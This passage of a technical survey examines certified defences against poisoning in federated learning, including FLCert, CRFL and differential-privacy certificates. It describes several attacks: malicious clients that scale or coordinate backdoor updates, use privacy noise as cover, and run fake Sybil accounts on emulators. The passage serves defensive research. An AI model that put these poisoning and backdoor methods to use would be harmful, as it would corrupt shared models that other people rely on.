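FLCert-P, the probabilistic variant, draws each group of $k$ clients at random from all $n$, so a client can belong to several groups. The prediction is the most common answer among the models for all possible groups. If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of groups without any of them is $\binom{n-m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. By the same reasoning as for bagging, the prediction is safe if

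$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the two labels' shares of the vote.

Ten clients can form 45 different groups of two, and each client belongs to nine of them. The table shows the worst case for two votes between cat and dog.

| Malicious clients | Groups they belong to | If the vote was 36 to 9 | If the vote was 45 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 to 9 | 45 to 0 |
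| 1 | 9 | 27 to 18 | 36 to 9 |
| 2 | 17 | 19 to 26 | 28 to 17 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 to 33 | 21 to 24 |

A vote of 36 to 9 has a certified radius of one client, and a unanimous vote has a radius of two. Two malicious clients affect 17 groups instead of 18 because one group contains both.

In the MNIST example, 1,000 clients can form 499,500 pairs, so the server trains models for only 500 of them and estimates the vote. It calculates a lower bound on the winner's share and assumes that all remaining votes go to the runner-up. Cao and colleagues limit the probability that any certificate in the test set is wrong to 0.1%.

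If all 500 models agree, this bound is about 97%, and FLCert-P certifies the prediction against 270 malicious clients. FLCert-D can certify a prediction against at most 250, because its proof assumes that every malicious client is in a different group. But FLCert-P has to estimate the vote, so its guarantee relies on a smaller lead than the one observed. In the experiments, FLCert-D had the higher certified accuracy when few clients were malicious, and FLCert-P when many were.

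An earlier version of FLCert-P used larger groups. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) trained 500 models, each on a random group of ten from 1,000 clients, and certified 88% of MNIST predictions against 20 malicious clients. A larger group gives its model more data but is more likely to include a malicious client. With groups of ten, even a prediction on which the models from all possible groups agreed could be certified against only about 66 malicious clients.

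#### Why the random version failed on two datasets

At its default settings, FLCert-P could not certify any prediction on CIFAR-10 or on HAR, a dataset of smartphone sensor readings from 30 people, against even one malicious client. It had only 20 models for CIFAR-10 and 15 for HAR. When all $N$ models agree, the lower bound on the winner's share is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{|D|}\right)^{1/N}$$

where $\alpha$ is the failure probability for the whole test set and $|D|$ is the number of test inputs. For CIFAR-10, with $\alpha$ = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, this comes to 45%. In other words, if only 45% of all possible models gave that answer, 20 random models would still agree on it once in ten million tries, which is the risk allowed per image. For HAR, the bound is 37%. Since both are below one half, the method abstains even when the vote is unanimous.

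A few more models would have changed this, since 27 unanimous models, with the same groups of five clients on CIFAR-10, would be enough to certify an image against one malicious client. If the defender needed a certificate for only one image, 20 models would be enough, because the defender could allot the full failure probability of 0.1% to that image. The bound would then be 71%, which gives a certified radius of four clients.

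On HAR, Cao and colleagues also tried 500 random pairs of clients, which gave some certified accuracy with up to 8 of the 30 clients malicious. Each client then had to help train about 33 models instead of one. Since 30 clients can form only 435 different pairs, training one model for every pair would take fewer models and give certificates with no failure probability.

### Later versions of grouping and voting

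Random grouping works less well when each client has only a few kinds of data. Nakada and colleagues gave each of 100 clients images of only two digits, so there were five types of client. With random groups of five, about a third would have no client with a given digit. Models trained without any 7s, for instance, would vote wrongly on every 7 in the test set.

CARVY-FL tries to put one client of each type in every group. Each client first trains briefly and sends an update. The server sorts the clients into types by how similar their updates are, then builds the groups and trains a model for each. With 50 images per client, CARVY-FL's certified accuracy on MNIST stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert, and above 60% with up to nine, compared with three. Without an attack, the two methods were about equally accurate.

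However, the server now groups clients according to information that they can falsify. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client could influence which type the server assigns it to. Such a client may also invalidate the voting proof, which requires every group without a malicious client to be the same as it would have been without the attack. The server sorts all the updates together, so one strange update could change the types it finds and move many honest clients to other groups. Even without an attack, the sorting went wrong in one run out of ten in two of the settings on a dataset of clothing images, and the server formed 25 groups instead of 20. The certified figures are therefore secure only if the server forms the groups before any client turns malicious. FLCert-D avoids this problem because each client's group depends only on its own ID.

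Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to agents that use rewards to learn how to act. They also group the agents by hashed ID and train one policy, or decision rule, per group. If the agent has a fixed list of actions, such as moving left or right, the policies vote and the guarantee is like FLCert's. If an action is a quantity, such as how hard to push, the agent uses the geometric median of the proposed actions, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. As long as there are fewer malicious agents than half the number of groups, they can shift the action only by a limited distance.

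### Why robust averaging does not certify predictions

Many defences keep a single shared model and replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme updates. Krum picks the update closest to the others. The median takes the middle value of each parameter across all clients, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. With the median, the update of −520 in the earlier example would have no more influence than one of −1.

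These rules can limit how far malicious clients move the model's parameters. But as Cao and colleagues note, this does not guarantee that a predicted label stays the same, since even a small change in the parameters can change a close prediction.

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a robust rule returns nearly the same probabilities as the honest average but changes the predicted label. Each client keeps its own model, and the server combines the models' predicted probabilities for each test input. Suppose the honest average is 50% cat, 49% dog and 1% deer. A robust rule might return 49% cat, 50% dog and 1% deer, which changes the label from cat to dog.

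They also prove that the trimmed mean preserves the label when the average has a large enough lead compared with how much the clients disagree. With 17 clients, of which four may send false answers, their theorem requires a lead of about 5.6 times the standard deviation of the clients' probabilities, measured for the label they disagree on most. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the lead must be at least 56 points. If it is 18 points or more, the theorem guarantees nothing, because no lead can exceed 100 points. The calculation also uses the honest outputs of all 17 clients, which the server does not have during an attack. The theorem covers false answers at prediction time, not poisoned training.

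Other guarantees for robust averaging cover the model's overall performance. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible one, provided the server has a small trusted dataset and at least one client is honest. Like the limits on total error in the first section, this limit allows a model that is good on average but wrong about one chosen image.

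Robust rules also fail in practice against some attacks. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) report that malicious clients got past eight defences while working independently and without knowing which defence was in use.

A defender can use a robust aggregation rule within each FLCert group without invalidating the certificate, which already holds even if a malicious client controls its whole group. With 200 groups on MNIST, certified accuracy was similar for the plain average, the trimmed mean and the median. It was lower for Krum, which trains less accurate models because it uses only one client's update in each round. In tests with known attacks, a single shared model generally did at least as well as FLCert when few clients were malicious, but FLCert did better when many were. The exception was FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes from 100 clean examples.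 Both approaches resisted the attacks when they used this rule.

### Adding noise to the shared model

To turn a limit on the parameters into a certificate, the defender has to show that every model within the limit gives the same label. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding noise to the model. After each round, the server averages the updates, shrinks the model's parameters if their overall size exceeds a threshold, and adds a little random noise to each one. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among them. Randomized smoothing works the same way but adds the noise to the data. Since the copies come from one trained model, CRFL avoids training hundreds of separate ones.

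The guarantee applies to a particular kind of backdoor attack. In one round, malicious clients add a pattern to some of their training samples, train on them and scale up their updates. They behave honestly in all other rounds. With one malicious client, the prediction is safe if the size of the pattern, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, is less than

$$\frac{\sigma}{a\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,q\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\right)^2\right)}{2K}}$$

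The square root grows with the lead in the vote, where $p_1$ is a lower bound on the winner's share and $p_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. $\sigma$ is the amount of noise the server adds in the round of the attack. The terms below it measure how strongly the client can affect the model:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | The client's weight in the average | 1/20 |
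| $\gamma$ | How much it scales up its update | 10 |
| $\tau$ | Its number of training steps in the round | 30 |
| $\eta$ | Its learning rate | 0.001 |
| $q$ | The share of each training batch that it poisons | 5% |
| $L$ | How much a change in a sample can alter the gradient | about 4.1 |

With $\sigma$ = 0.01 and vote shares of 70% and 10%, the radius is about 1.3. The patterns in the experiments had a size of 0.1, so the certificate would cover them. If two clients attack in the same way, the radius halves.

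$K$ accounts for the honest rounds after the attack, which gradually reduce its effect. In theory, enough of these rounds could make the radius as large as the defender likes. But at the settings Xie and colleagues used, the limit on the parameters is at least 200 times the noise, so $K$ is practically 1 and the later rounds add almost nothing to the guarantee.

The proof also requires a convex loss, meaning one whose graph has a single valley, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested CRFL only on logistic regression, a linear classifier. Their attackers also changed the labels of the poisoned samples, but the value of $L$ in the experiments covers only changes to the features, so the certificate, like RAB's, covers the pattern but not the false labels.

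#### The dispute over what a malicious client can do

Cao and colleagues compared CRFL with FLCert and gave CRFL a certified accuracy of zero as soon as one client was malicious. They argue that a malicious client can change its data without limit, while CRFL's guarantee assumes a limited change. They derived the zero from this argument, not from an attack on CRFL. With no malicious clients, CRFL was more accurate than FLCert.

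Xie and colleagues claim protection only against limited changes. They describe their guarantee as applying at the level of features, samples and clients, because the formula includes the size of the pattern, the share of poisoned samples and the number of attackers. These limits apply together, so a guarantee against two malicious clients holds only if both also stay within the assumed pattern size, poisoning rate and scaling. Xie and colleagues also note that the voting approach requires hundreds of models, while CRFL works with the standard training procedure.

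For the phone attacker, Cao and colleagues have the better argument, because the attacker chooses most of the values in the table and the server cannot check them. If the client in the example scaled its update by 1,000 instead of 10, the radius would fall from 1.3 to 0.013, well below the size of the pattern. The server could instead cap the size of every update it receives, as methods based on client-level differential privacy do.

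CRFL's assumptions are more reasonable when the client itself is honest but someone has tampered with its data. Suppose 20 hospitals train a model together using agreed software, and an outsider has slightly retouched some of one hospital's scans. The software fixes the learning rate and the number of steps and does not scale up the update, so the defender only has to assume limits on how many scans the outsider changed and by how much. FLCert would treat the whole hospital as malicious, which is safer, but it would have only 20 participants to divide into groups. If the outsider kept changing scans throughout training, CRFL's proof would not apply as it stands, though Xie and colleagues suggest that it could extend to repeated attacks by analysing each one in turn.

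### Fake clients

FLCert's budget is measured in accounts, and one person can create many of them. Raj and colleagues call this a Sybil attack, in which one attacker or a small group takes part under many identities. According to Mouri and colleagues, attackers can run fake clients on emulators at fairly low cost, though a system that verifies its clients may detect them.

FLCert-D's radius can never exceed half the number of groups, however many clients take part. With 500 groups, the limit is 250 clients:

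| Clients in total | Largest share of malicious clients covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (MNIST) | 25% |
| 80,000 (Reddit, where the task is to predict the next word) | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

In a large system, 251 fake accounts might go unnoticed, but that is more than any certificate covers. Using more groups would raise the limit but reduce accuracy somewhat.

Fake accounts can do less damage than the proof allows. If the hash spreads 100 of them randomly over 500 groups, they reach about 91 groups on average, because some land in the same group. The certificate still allows for 100 affected groups, which is sensible if the attacker can find out which group an account belongs to and keep registering new accounts until they reach 100 groups.

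Grouping clients by something harder to obtain than an account would protect better. For example, the server could hash a verified phone number instead of the user ID. All accounts with the same number would then join the same group and together could change only one vote. The radius would be measured in phone numbers, so the attacker would need 251 of them instead of 251 emulated phones. With FLCert-P, the server would have to draw phone numbers at random and include every account linked to each number drawn.

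## Guarantees from differential privacy: per sample and per client

FLCert limits a malicious client's influence by keeping the client out of most of the models. Differential privacy limits that influence within a single shared model by making training random enough that no one contributor can change the outcome much. Its original purpose is to stop people from learning about an individual from published results, which is why Google and Apple have used it in federated learning. A model that barely depends on one person's data is also hard for that person to poison.

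A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $E$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0, so $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65. If training on the clean data has a 20% chance of producing a model that calls a certain picture a dog, training on a neighbouring dataset has at most a 33% chance. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes this bound stricter, and $\delta$ allows a small extra probability. The guarantee also applies to anything calculated from the model, including its predictions.

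The unit of the certificate depends on which datasets count as neighbours, which the definition leaves open. The guarantee is per sample if neighbours differ by one sample, and per client if they differ by one client. A per-client guarantee covers everything that client contributes, so it is much stronger at the same $\varepsilon$.

### Two ways to add the noise

Xie, Long and colleagues (2023) derived both per-sample and per-client certificates in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. Some of them had earlier developed CRFL.

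In the per-client version, the server adds the noise. In each round it picks $m$ clients at random and collects their updates $\Delta_i$. It shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a threshold $S$, which is called clipping. Then it adds Gaussian noise to the sum and divides by $m$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_i \text{clip}(\Delta_i, S) + \text{noise}\right)$$

The standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma S$, where the defender chooses $\sigma$. On MNIST, $S$ was 0.7, so the previous section's attacker's update of −520 would have had the same effect as an update of −0.7. The server divides the noise by $m$, so a system with many clients can tolerate more noise.

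Adding or removing one clipped update changes the sum by at most $S$, and the noise is scaled to that bound. But if an honest client turns malicious, its update can change from length $S$ in one direction to length $S$ in the opposite direction, which changes the sum by $2S$. Such a client should probably count as two changes, as a replaced image does in DPA. Xie and colleagues count it as one, and counting it as two would halve the numbers of clients given below.

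In the per-sample version, the clients add the noise. Each client trains with DP-SGD. At each step, it draws a random batch of its own samples, clips each sample's gradient, adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and uses the result to adjust its model. The server then averages the clients' updates as usual. Each sample belongs to only one client, so the $\varepsilon$ of the shared model is the largest of the clients' $\varepsilon$ values rather than their sum.

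Every round of training uses the data again and so increases $\varepsilon$. Choosing participants at random slows this increase, because a sample has no effect in rounds that leave out its owner. Xie and colleagues accounted for this random choice in a simpler scheme with one training step per round. With 10 of 30 clients taking part in each round, their analysis gave an $\varepsilon$ of 0.87 after 200 rounds, while an earlier analysis that ignored the random choice gave 2.70 for the same training.

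### From one client to several

The definition compares datasets that are one client apart. To cover $k$ malicious clients, the proof goes through a chain of datasets $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_k$, in which each differs from the one before by a single client. Every step multiplies the bound by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds another $\delta$:

$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in E] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_k) \in E] + \left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)\delta$$

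This weaker guarantee for several changes at once is called group privacy.

The prediction is the label with the highest average confidence over all the models that the random training could produce. Write $F_A$ for the winner's average confidence and $F_B$ for the runner-up's. If $\delta$ is 0, $k$ malicious clients can at worst divide $F_A$ by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by the same factor. The winner stays ahead as long as

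$$e^{-k\varepsilon} F_A > e^{k\varepsilon} F_B, \quad \text{or} \quad k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

With $\delta$ included, the prediction is safe against any $k$ smaller than

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

The same formula works for samples if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are per sample. As with FLCert, the certificate applies to one exact test input.

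The table shows three cases with $\delta = 0$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Winner's confidence | Runner-up's confidence | $K$ | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 2.2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 10% | 4.4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 30% | 1.7 | 1 |

Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles $K$ if the models' confidences stay the same. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, and if that noise changes the confidences to 70% and 30%, the smaller $\varepsilon$ covers fewer clients than the larger one.

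### The best amount of noise

Some intermediate $\varepsilon$ therefore gives the largest certificates. Xie and colleagues searched for this value on MNIST, using only the digits 0 and 1 and dividing the images among 200 clients. Training lasted three rounds, with $\delta = 0.0029$. The last column below gives the value of $K$ from their formula for an image that every model classifies with complete confidence, so no image can have a larger $K$.

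| $\varepsilon$ | Average accuracy of a model | Highest possible $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 99.7% | 1.5 |
| 0.87 | 98.9% | 3.5 |
| 0.63 | 97.4% | 4.5 |
| 0.42 | 89.2% | 6.2 |
| 0.28 | 72.8% | 8.4 |

The best results came at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.63, where the largest certificate covered about four malicious clients. At higher values, the ceiling on certificates is lower. At lower values, the models' predictions are less accurate and less certain, so the images' certificates fall further below the ceiling. When clients had uneven mixtures of digits, the shared model was less accurate and the largest certificate was smaller.

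Four of 200 clients is 2%. FLCert certified 81% of predictions on all ten digits with 10% of clients malicious, so it gave a much stronger guarantee on a harder task.

On other data, the setting that gave the largest certificates made the models inaccurate. For telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, that setting was an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.15, where average accuracy was 64%, compared with 82% without noise. For classifying tweets as positive or negative, the best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.22. Accuracy at almost the same $\varepsilon$ was 55%, barely better than chance, though it was only 64% without noise. The CIFAR-10 models started from a network trained on a similar dataset, and the certificate does not cover poisoning of that earlier data.

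Averaging the predictions of many private models recovers some accuracy. In another CIFAR-10 experiment with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.53, the average of 100 models classified 86.5% of test images correctly. Certified accuracy was 37.8% against two malicious clients, 11.5% against three and zero against five. In tests with four known attacks, however, five malicious clients never brought accuracy below 85%. A backdoor attack by five clients cut the accuracy of plain federated averaging to 55%. The median and several other robust rules resisted the attacks about as well as the private models did, but they offer no certificate.

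The server's clipping method also affects $K$. Xie and colleagues compared four methods at the same $\varepsilon$, and none was best on all three datasets. The method that leaves the models most confident gives the largest $K$. Two of the methods set the clipping threshold to the median size of the clients' updates. This median reveals a little about the clients, so the privacy proof does not strictly cover those two methods.

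### A thousand training runs

Clipping and noise barely slow training, lengthening a round on the tweets from 6.06 to 6.11 seconds. Most of the computation goes into estimating $F_A$ and $F_B$, for which Xie and colleagues repeated the whole training 1,000 times. In a real system, the phones would have to take part in all of those runs.

The certificates for four clients treat the measured averages as exact, but 1,000 runs still leave some uncertainty. To be 99% confident about an image, the defender has to lower the winner's average by 4.8 percentage points and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.63, this reduces the highest possible $K$ from 4.5 to 2.3, so the certificate covers at most two clients. Xie and colleagues report smaller numbers with this correction, but they leave it out of their main results.

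Repeated training also uses up privacy, because each run draws on the clients' data again. Simply adding up 1,000 runs at 0.63 gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 630, which is too large to protect anyone's privacy. The certificate can still use 0.63, because it concerns the average over runs and each run satisfies that limit separately. Xie and colleagues offer a compromise for CIFAR-10, with 70 runs at 0.145 each, for a total of about 10. The certificates then cover about four clients with 80% confidence. But an $\varepsilon$ of 10 still allows one client's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of 22,000, so a defender who wants both privacy and a certificate has to give up much of one of them.

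### Limiting the attacker's success

Differential privacy can also limit how well an attack works overall. Xie and colleagues measure this by the attacker's loss. For a backdoor attack, it is the model's average error when the "correct" answer for every image with the trigger is the label the attacker wants. The attacker tries to make this loss small. If $J$ is its expected value without an attack and $\delta$ is 0, then $k$ malicious clients cannot push it below

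$$e^{-k\varepsilon} J$$

At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, halving the loss takes at least two malicious clients, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least five.

Here a smaller $\varepsilon$ gave a better guarantee in every experiment, because this measure does not reward correct predictions. A model that mostly guesses can score well if the attacker has not made it favour the wrong label. The limit is an average over many images, so, like the bounds from Steinhardt and colleagues, it does not protect any particular image.

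The limit came close to the results of real attacks when few clients were malicious, but fell well below them when more were. Multiplying the malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference to the attacks because the server clipped those updates.

### Comparing five clients with twelve samples

Xie and colleagues also compare per-client and per-sample privacy on MNIST, at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4. The per-client version certified robustness to up to about five malicious clients, which they equate to roughly 1,250 poisoned samples, while the per-sample version did so for up to about 12 poisoned samples. They conclude that the per-client version can tolerate many more poisoned samples at the same $\varepsilon$.

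The conclusion is right, since a per-client certificate doesn't limit how many samples a malicious client poisons, but the numbers are questionable. Five clients is more than the maximum of four that the paper reports elsewhere for any $\varepsilon$. The figure of 1,250 samples implies 250 per client, but MNIST has only 12,665 training images of 0s and 1s. Divided among 200 clients, that is about 63 each, so five clients would hold about 320.

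The per-client experiment also had more clients than the per-sample one (200 rather than ten) and a larger $\delta$ (0.0029 rather than 0.00001). The difference in $\delta$ alone could account for most of the gap between five and 12. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.42, the highest possible $K$ is 6.2 with the larger $\delta$ and 13.0 with the smaller one, whatever the unit.

The per-sample version's models averaged 99.7% accuracy at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.46, while the per-client version's models averaged 89.2% at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.42. Hiding one image among thousands takes much less noise than hiding one client among 200.

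#### Who has to follow the rules

A more important difference is what each version assumes about the attacker. In the per-client version, the server clips the updates and adds the noise, so the certificate requires an honest server but assumes nothing about what malicious clients send.

In the per-sample version, the clients themselves draw batches at random, clip every gradient and add noise. The proof assumes that even the attackers' devices do this correctly and that the attacker changes only the data. If one device skips these steps, its update can have an unlimited effect on the model even if none of its samples are poisoned, and the certificate no longer applies.

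Xie and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that devices often run a fixed training program supplied with the app. This is reasonable for the 20 hospitals in the previous section, where an outsider has retouched some scans but the agreed software is intact. The phone attacker may be running fake clients on an emulator, so the assumption is not reasonable in that case.

### An attack that uses the noise as cover

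Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, challenge the idea that differential privacy makes federated learning more robust. They describe a backdoor attack in which malicious clients coordinate their updates. Defences that look for suspicious updates struggle to detect it because honest updates are noisy too. The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six such defences on four datasets.

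This is consistent with the certificates, because the attack falls outside their budget. Li and colleagues attack a system with per-sample privacy in which the clients add the noise. The attackers fully control their own devices, so they break the assumption that every device follows the training procedure.

The number of poisoned samples would also be far too large. In their first experiments, on MNIST with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, 30 of 120 clients took part in each round. Six of the 30 were malicious, and half of each malicious client's data was poisoned. With about 500 images per client, that is roughly 1,500 poisoned images per round. At the same $\varepsilon$, and with the $\delta$ from Xie and colleagues' per-sample experiments, the highest possible $K$ is 6.0. Even if the malicious devices had followed the procedure, no certificate of this kind could have covered that many poisoned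 images.

Per-client privacy would be a better match for this attacker, because the server would clip whatever the malicious clients sent and add noise to it. The proof already accounts for coordination among them. But with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of 0.0029, the certificate could cover at most three clients, and this attack used six per round. The attack needs only two, so a smaller version could fall within that limit, and a certified prediction would then be safe from it.

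To counter attacks beyond the budget, a defender could try combining differential privacy with a filter for suspicious updates. Xie and colleagues suggest such combinations and expect them to make the system more robust, but Li and colleagues found that the two defences can interfere with each other. Malicious clients that added the required noise produced backdoors that were weaker but harder to detect, while leaving out the noise made the backdoors stronger but easier to detect.

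A filter can also invalidate the certificate. The privacy guarantee survives an additional defence only if that defence works on results that already contain the noise, although Xie and colleagues write that it survives any additional defence. If the server filters the raw updates first, one malicious client might change which honest clients the filter removes, and so alter the sum by more than the noise allows for.

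### Counting a whole group at once

The group privacy argument is crude because it moves through a chain of datasets and assumes the worst case at every step. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, tried to calculate the combined effect of all the poisoned samples. They certify individual predictions of models that one defender trains with DP-SGD on data held in one place, so they don't need to assume that any devices are honest.

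If each sample has a probability $q$ of being in a batch, the probability that the batch contains at least one of $r$ poisoned samples is

$$1 - (1-q)^r$$

Liu and colleagues replaced $q$ with this probability in the usual privacy calculation. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, they reported 52.21% certified accuracy at a radius of 80 samples, using 1,000 models. The best of the earlier methods they tested, which included bagging and DPA, reached 27.23%.

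The proof does not support radii this large. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out that the analysis ignores how more poisoned samples can have a larger effect on a batch. Two poisoned samples in the same batch can shift the sum of the gradients by twice the clipping limit, but the formula treats them as one. If 80 of 60,000 images are poisoned, about 1.3% of batches of 128 contain at least two poisoned images. Training uses thousands of batches, so a certificate has to allow for this. The 2026 paper therefore also compares its method with a corrected version of Liu and colleagues' analysis.

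#### Using the whole privacy curve

A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describes only part of what a training procedure guarantees. The same procedure satisfies the definition for many pairs, with a smaller $\delta$ for every larger $\varepsilon$. The 2026 paper uses the whole curve, called a privacy profile and written $\delta(\varepsilon)$. It calculates this curve directly for datasets that differ by $r$ samples, so it needs no chain. If the winner's share of the vote is at least $p_1$ and the runner-up's at most $p_2$, the prediction is safe when

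$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\left(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\right) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\left(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\right) > 1$$

The first term is the smallest share the winner could have after an attack. The second is the smallest share that all labels other than the runner-up could have together. If the two add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead. Each term can use whichever $\varepsilon$ gives the best bound.

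The method treats insertions and deletions separately. For a radius of 80, it checks 81 cases, from 80 insertions and no deletions to no insertions and 80 deletions. For DP-SGD, the paper proves that no larger radius can be certified without knowing more about how the models behave.

A rough calculation shows how much this can gain. The paper trained CIFAR-10 models for eight passes over the data, in batches of 128 with $\sigma = 3$, and notes that at such settings DP-SGD behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise. For two classes, the certified radius is then about

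$$\frac{\sigma}{q\sqrt{T}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps, here 3,125. If 90% of the models agree, the radius is 26 samples. For the same training and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, the guarantee for one sample has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.15. Putting that into Xie and colleagues' formula, with confidences of 90% and 10%, gives a radius of only seven.

DPA with 100 parts would certify a 90-to-10 vote against 40 insertions or deletions. DP-SGD is still useful where its models agree more often than DPA's submodels, each of which would be trained on only 500 of the 50,000 images. DP-SGD also needs many full training runs, as in the federated case, and the paper lists both this and the loss of accuracy as limitations.

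DPA itself turns out to be a special case of differential privacy. Imagine that the defender picks one of the $N$ submodels at random and uses its prediction. Inserting or deleting a sample affects only one submodel, so it changes the outcome with a probability of at most $1/N$. This satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/N$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, the formula for $K$ becomes

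$$K = \frac{F_A - F_B}{2\delta} = \frac{N\,(F_A - F_B)}{2}$$

which is half the vote margin, the same radius that Levine and Feizi proved by counting votes. (The paper also counts a replacement as one change, although DPA has to count it as two.)

Describing different defences in the same terms makes it possible to combine them, which is how the paper adds noise on the test image to DPA. If the noise alone has a privacy profile $\delta_b(\varepsilon)$, then DPA with noise has the profile

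$$\frac{r}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

for $r$ inserted or deleted samples. With 100 submodels and ten such changes, the proof gives up 10% of the vote as lost to poisoning and applies the limit from the noise to the other 90%. The paper combines DP-SGD with noise on the test image in the same way, calculating the joint profile numerically.

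## When a guarantee at one level implies one at another

A defender may have a certificate in one unit but worry about an attacker who is easier to describe in another. Whether the certificate helps depends on how the units overlap. In an invented dataset the size of MNIST, 1,000 clients each hold 60 images of 784 pixels. For one test image, three separate defences give certified radii of 12 features, 500 inserted or deleted samples, and 100 clients. These radii are close to results that FPA, DPA and FLCert achieved on MNIST.

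### From clients to samples

A client radius of 100 implies a sample radius of at least 100, because altering 100 samples affects at most 100 clients, and the certificate covers any behaviour by those clients.

The certificate covers many more altered images when they are concentrated in fewer clients, up to all 6,000 images held by any 100 clients. It does not cover 101 altered images held by 101 different clients. Choosing images at random is almost as effective as deliberately choosing them from different clients, since about 105 random images already involve 100 clients on average. The share of poisoned data is therefore a poor guide to whether a per-client certificate applies, because the certificate can cover an attack on 10% of the images but not another on 0.17%.

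Differential privacy follows the same pattern. Xie and colleagues note that a training procedure with per-client privacy also has per-sample privacy at the same ε, because a client could alter just one of its samples. This holds if a client that alters its data counts as one change. If it counts as two, the per-sample ε doubles, for example from 0.5 to 1.

*Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) notes that privacy for any one user does not ensure the same privacy for a group of records from different users. It also describes group privacy as more general than user-level privacy, but that is true only if no user has more records than the group size.

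A client may also not correspond to a single person. Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *ULDP-FL*, consider federated learning among organisations such as hospitals or credit card companies, where one person can have records at several of them. Someone who feeds false transactions to three card companies affects three clients, so a client radius of three covers only one such person. They instead limit each person's total influence across all the organisations. Their method assumes that the organisations follow the rules, so it would not replace a certificate against a malicious organisation.

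### From samples to clients

Going from a sample-level guarantee to a client-level one uses up far more of the radius. A client that replaces all 60 of its images makes 60 deletions and 60 insertions, or 120 changes. A sample radius of 500 covers four such clients, who make 480 changes, but not five. If a replacement counted as one change, as it does in bagging, the same radius would cover eight.

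These figures hold only if no client can contribute more than 60 images. In general, if each client has $n$ samples and may submit at most $k$ after an attack, a sample radius of $R$ covers

$$\left\lfloor \frac{R}{n+k} \right\rfloor$$

clients. Without a cap on $k$, a single client could insert 501 images, and the certificate would cover no clients at all. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason that per-sample certificates do not protect federated learning.

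A cap does not help against false updates. No number of altered images corresponds to an update of −520, so no sample radius covers it. The conversion is useful when the defender holds the data and knows who contributed what, or when the clients run software the defender can trust.

Even then, a converted guarantee is much weaker than one certified directly for the unit in question. DPA's guarantee of 500 samples converts to four clients, while FLCert certifies 100 clients directly. Converting FLCert's guarantee gives 100 samples, compared with DPA's 500.

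### Choosing a cap

Real contributors rarely supply equal amounts of data, such as 60 images each. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used 240,173 emails written by Enron employees. The average sender had 13.2 emails in the training set, but the median was two and the maximum was 5,049.

Suppose a defender has a certificate that covers 500 inserted or deleted emails, and also caps each sender's contribution. The last column is calculated from the average and the median.

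| Cap per sender | Malicious senders covered | Emails kept, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 15% |
| 5 | 50 | 27% |
| 10 | 25 | 45% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

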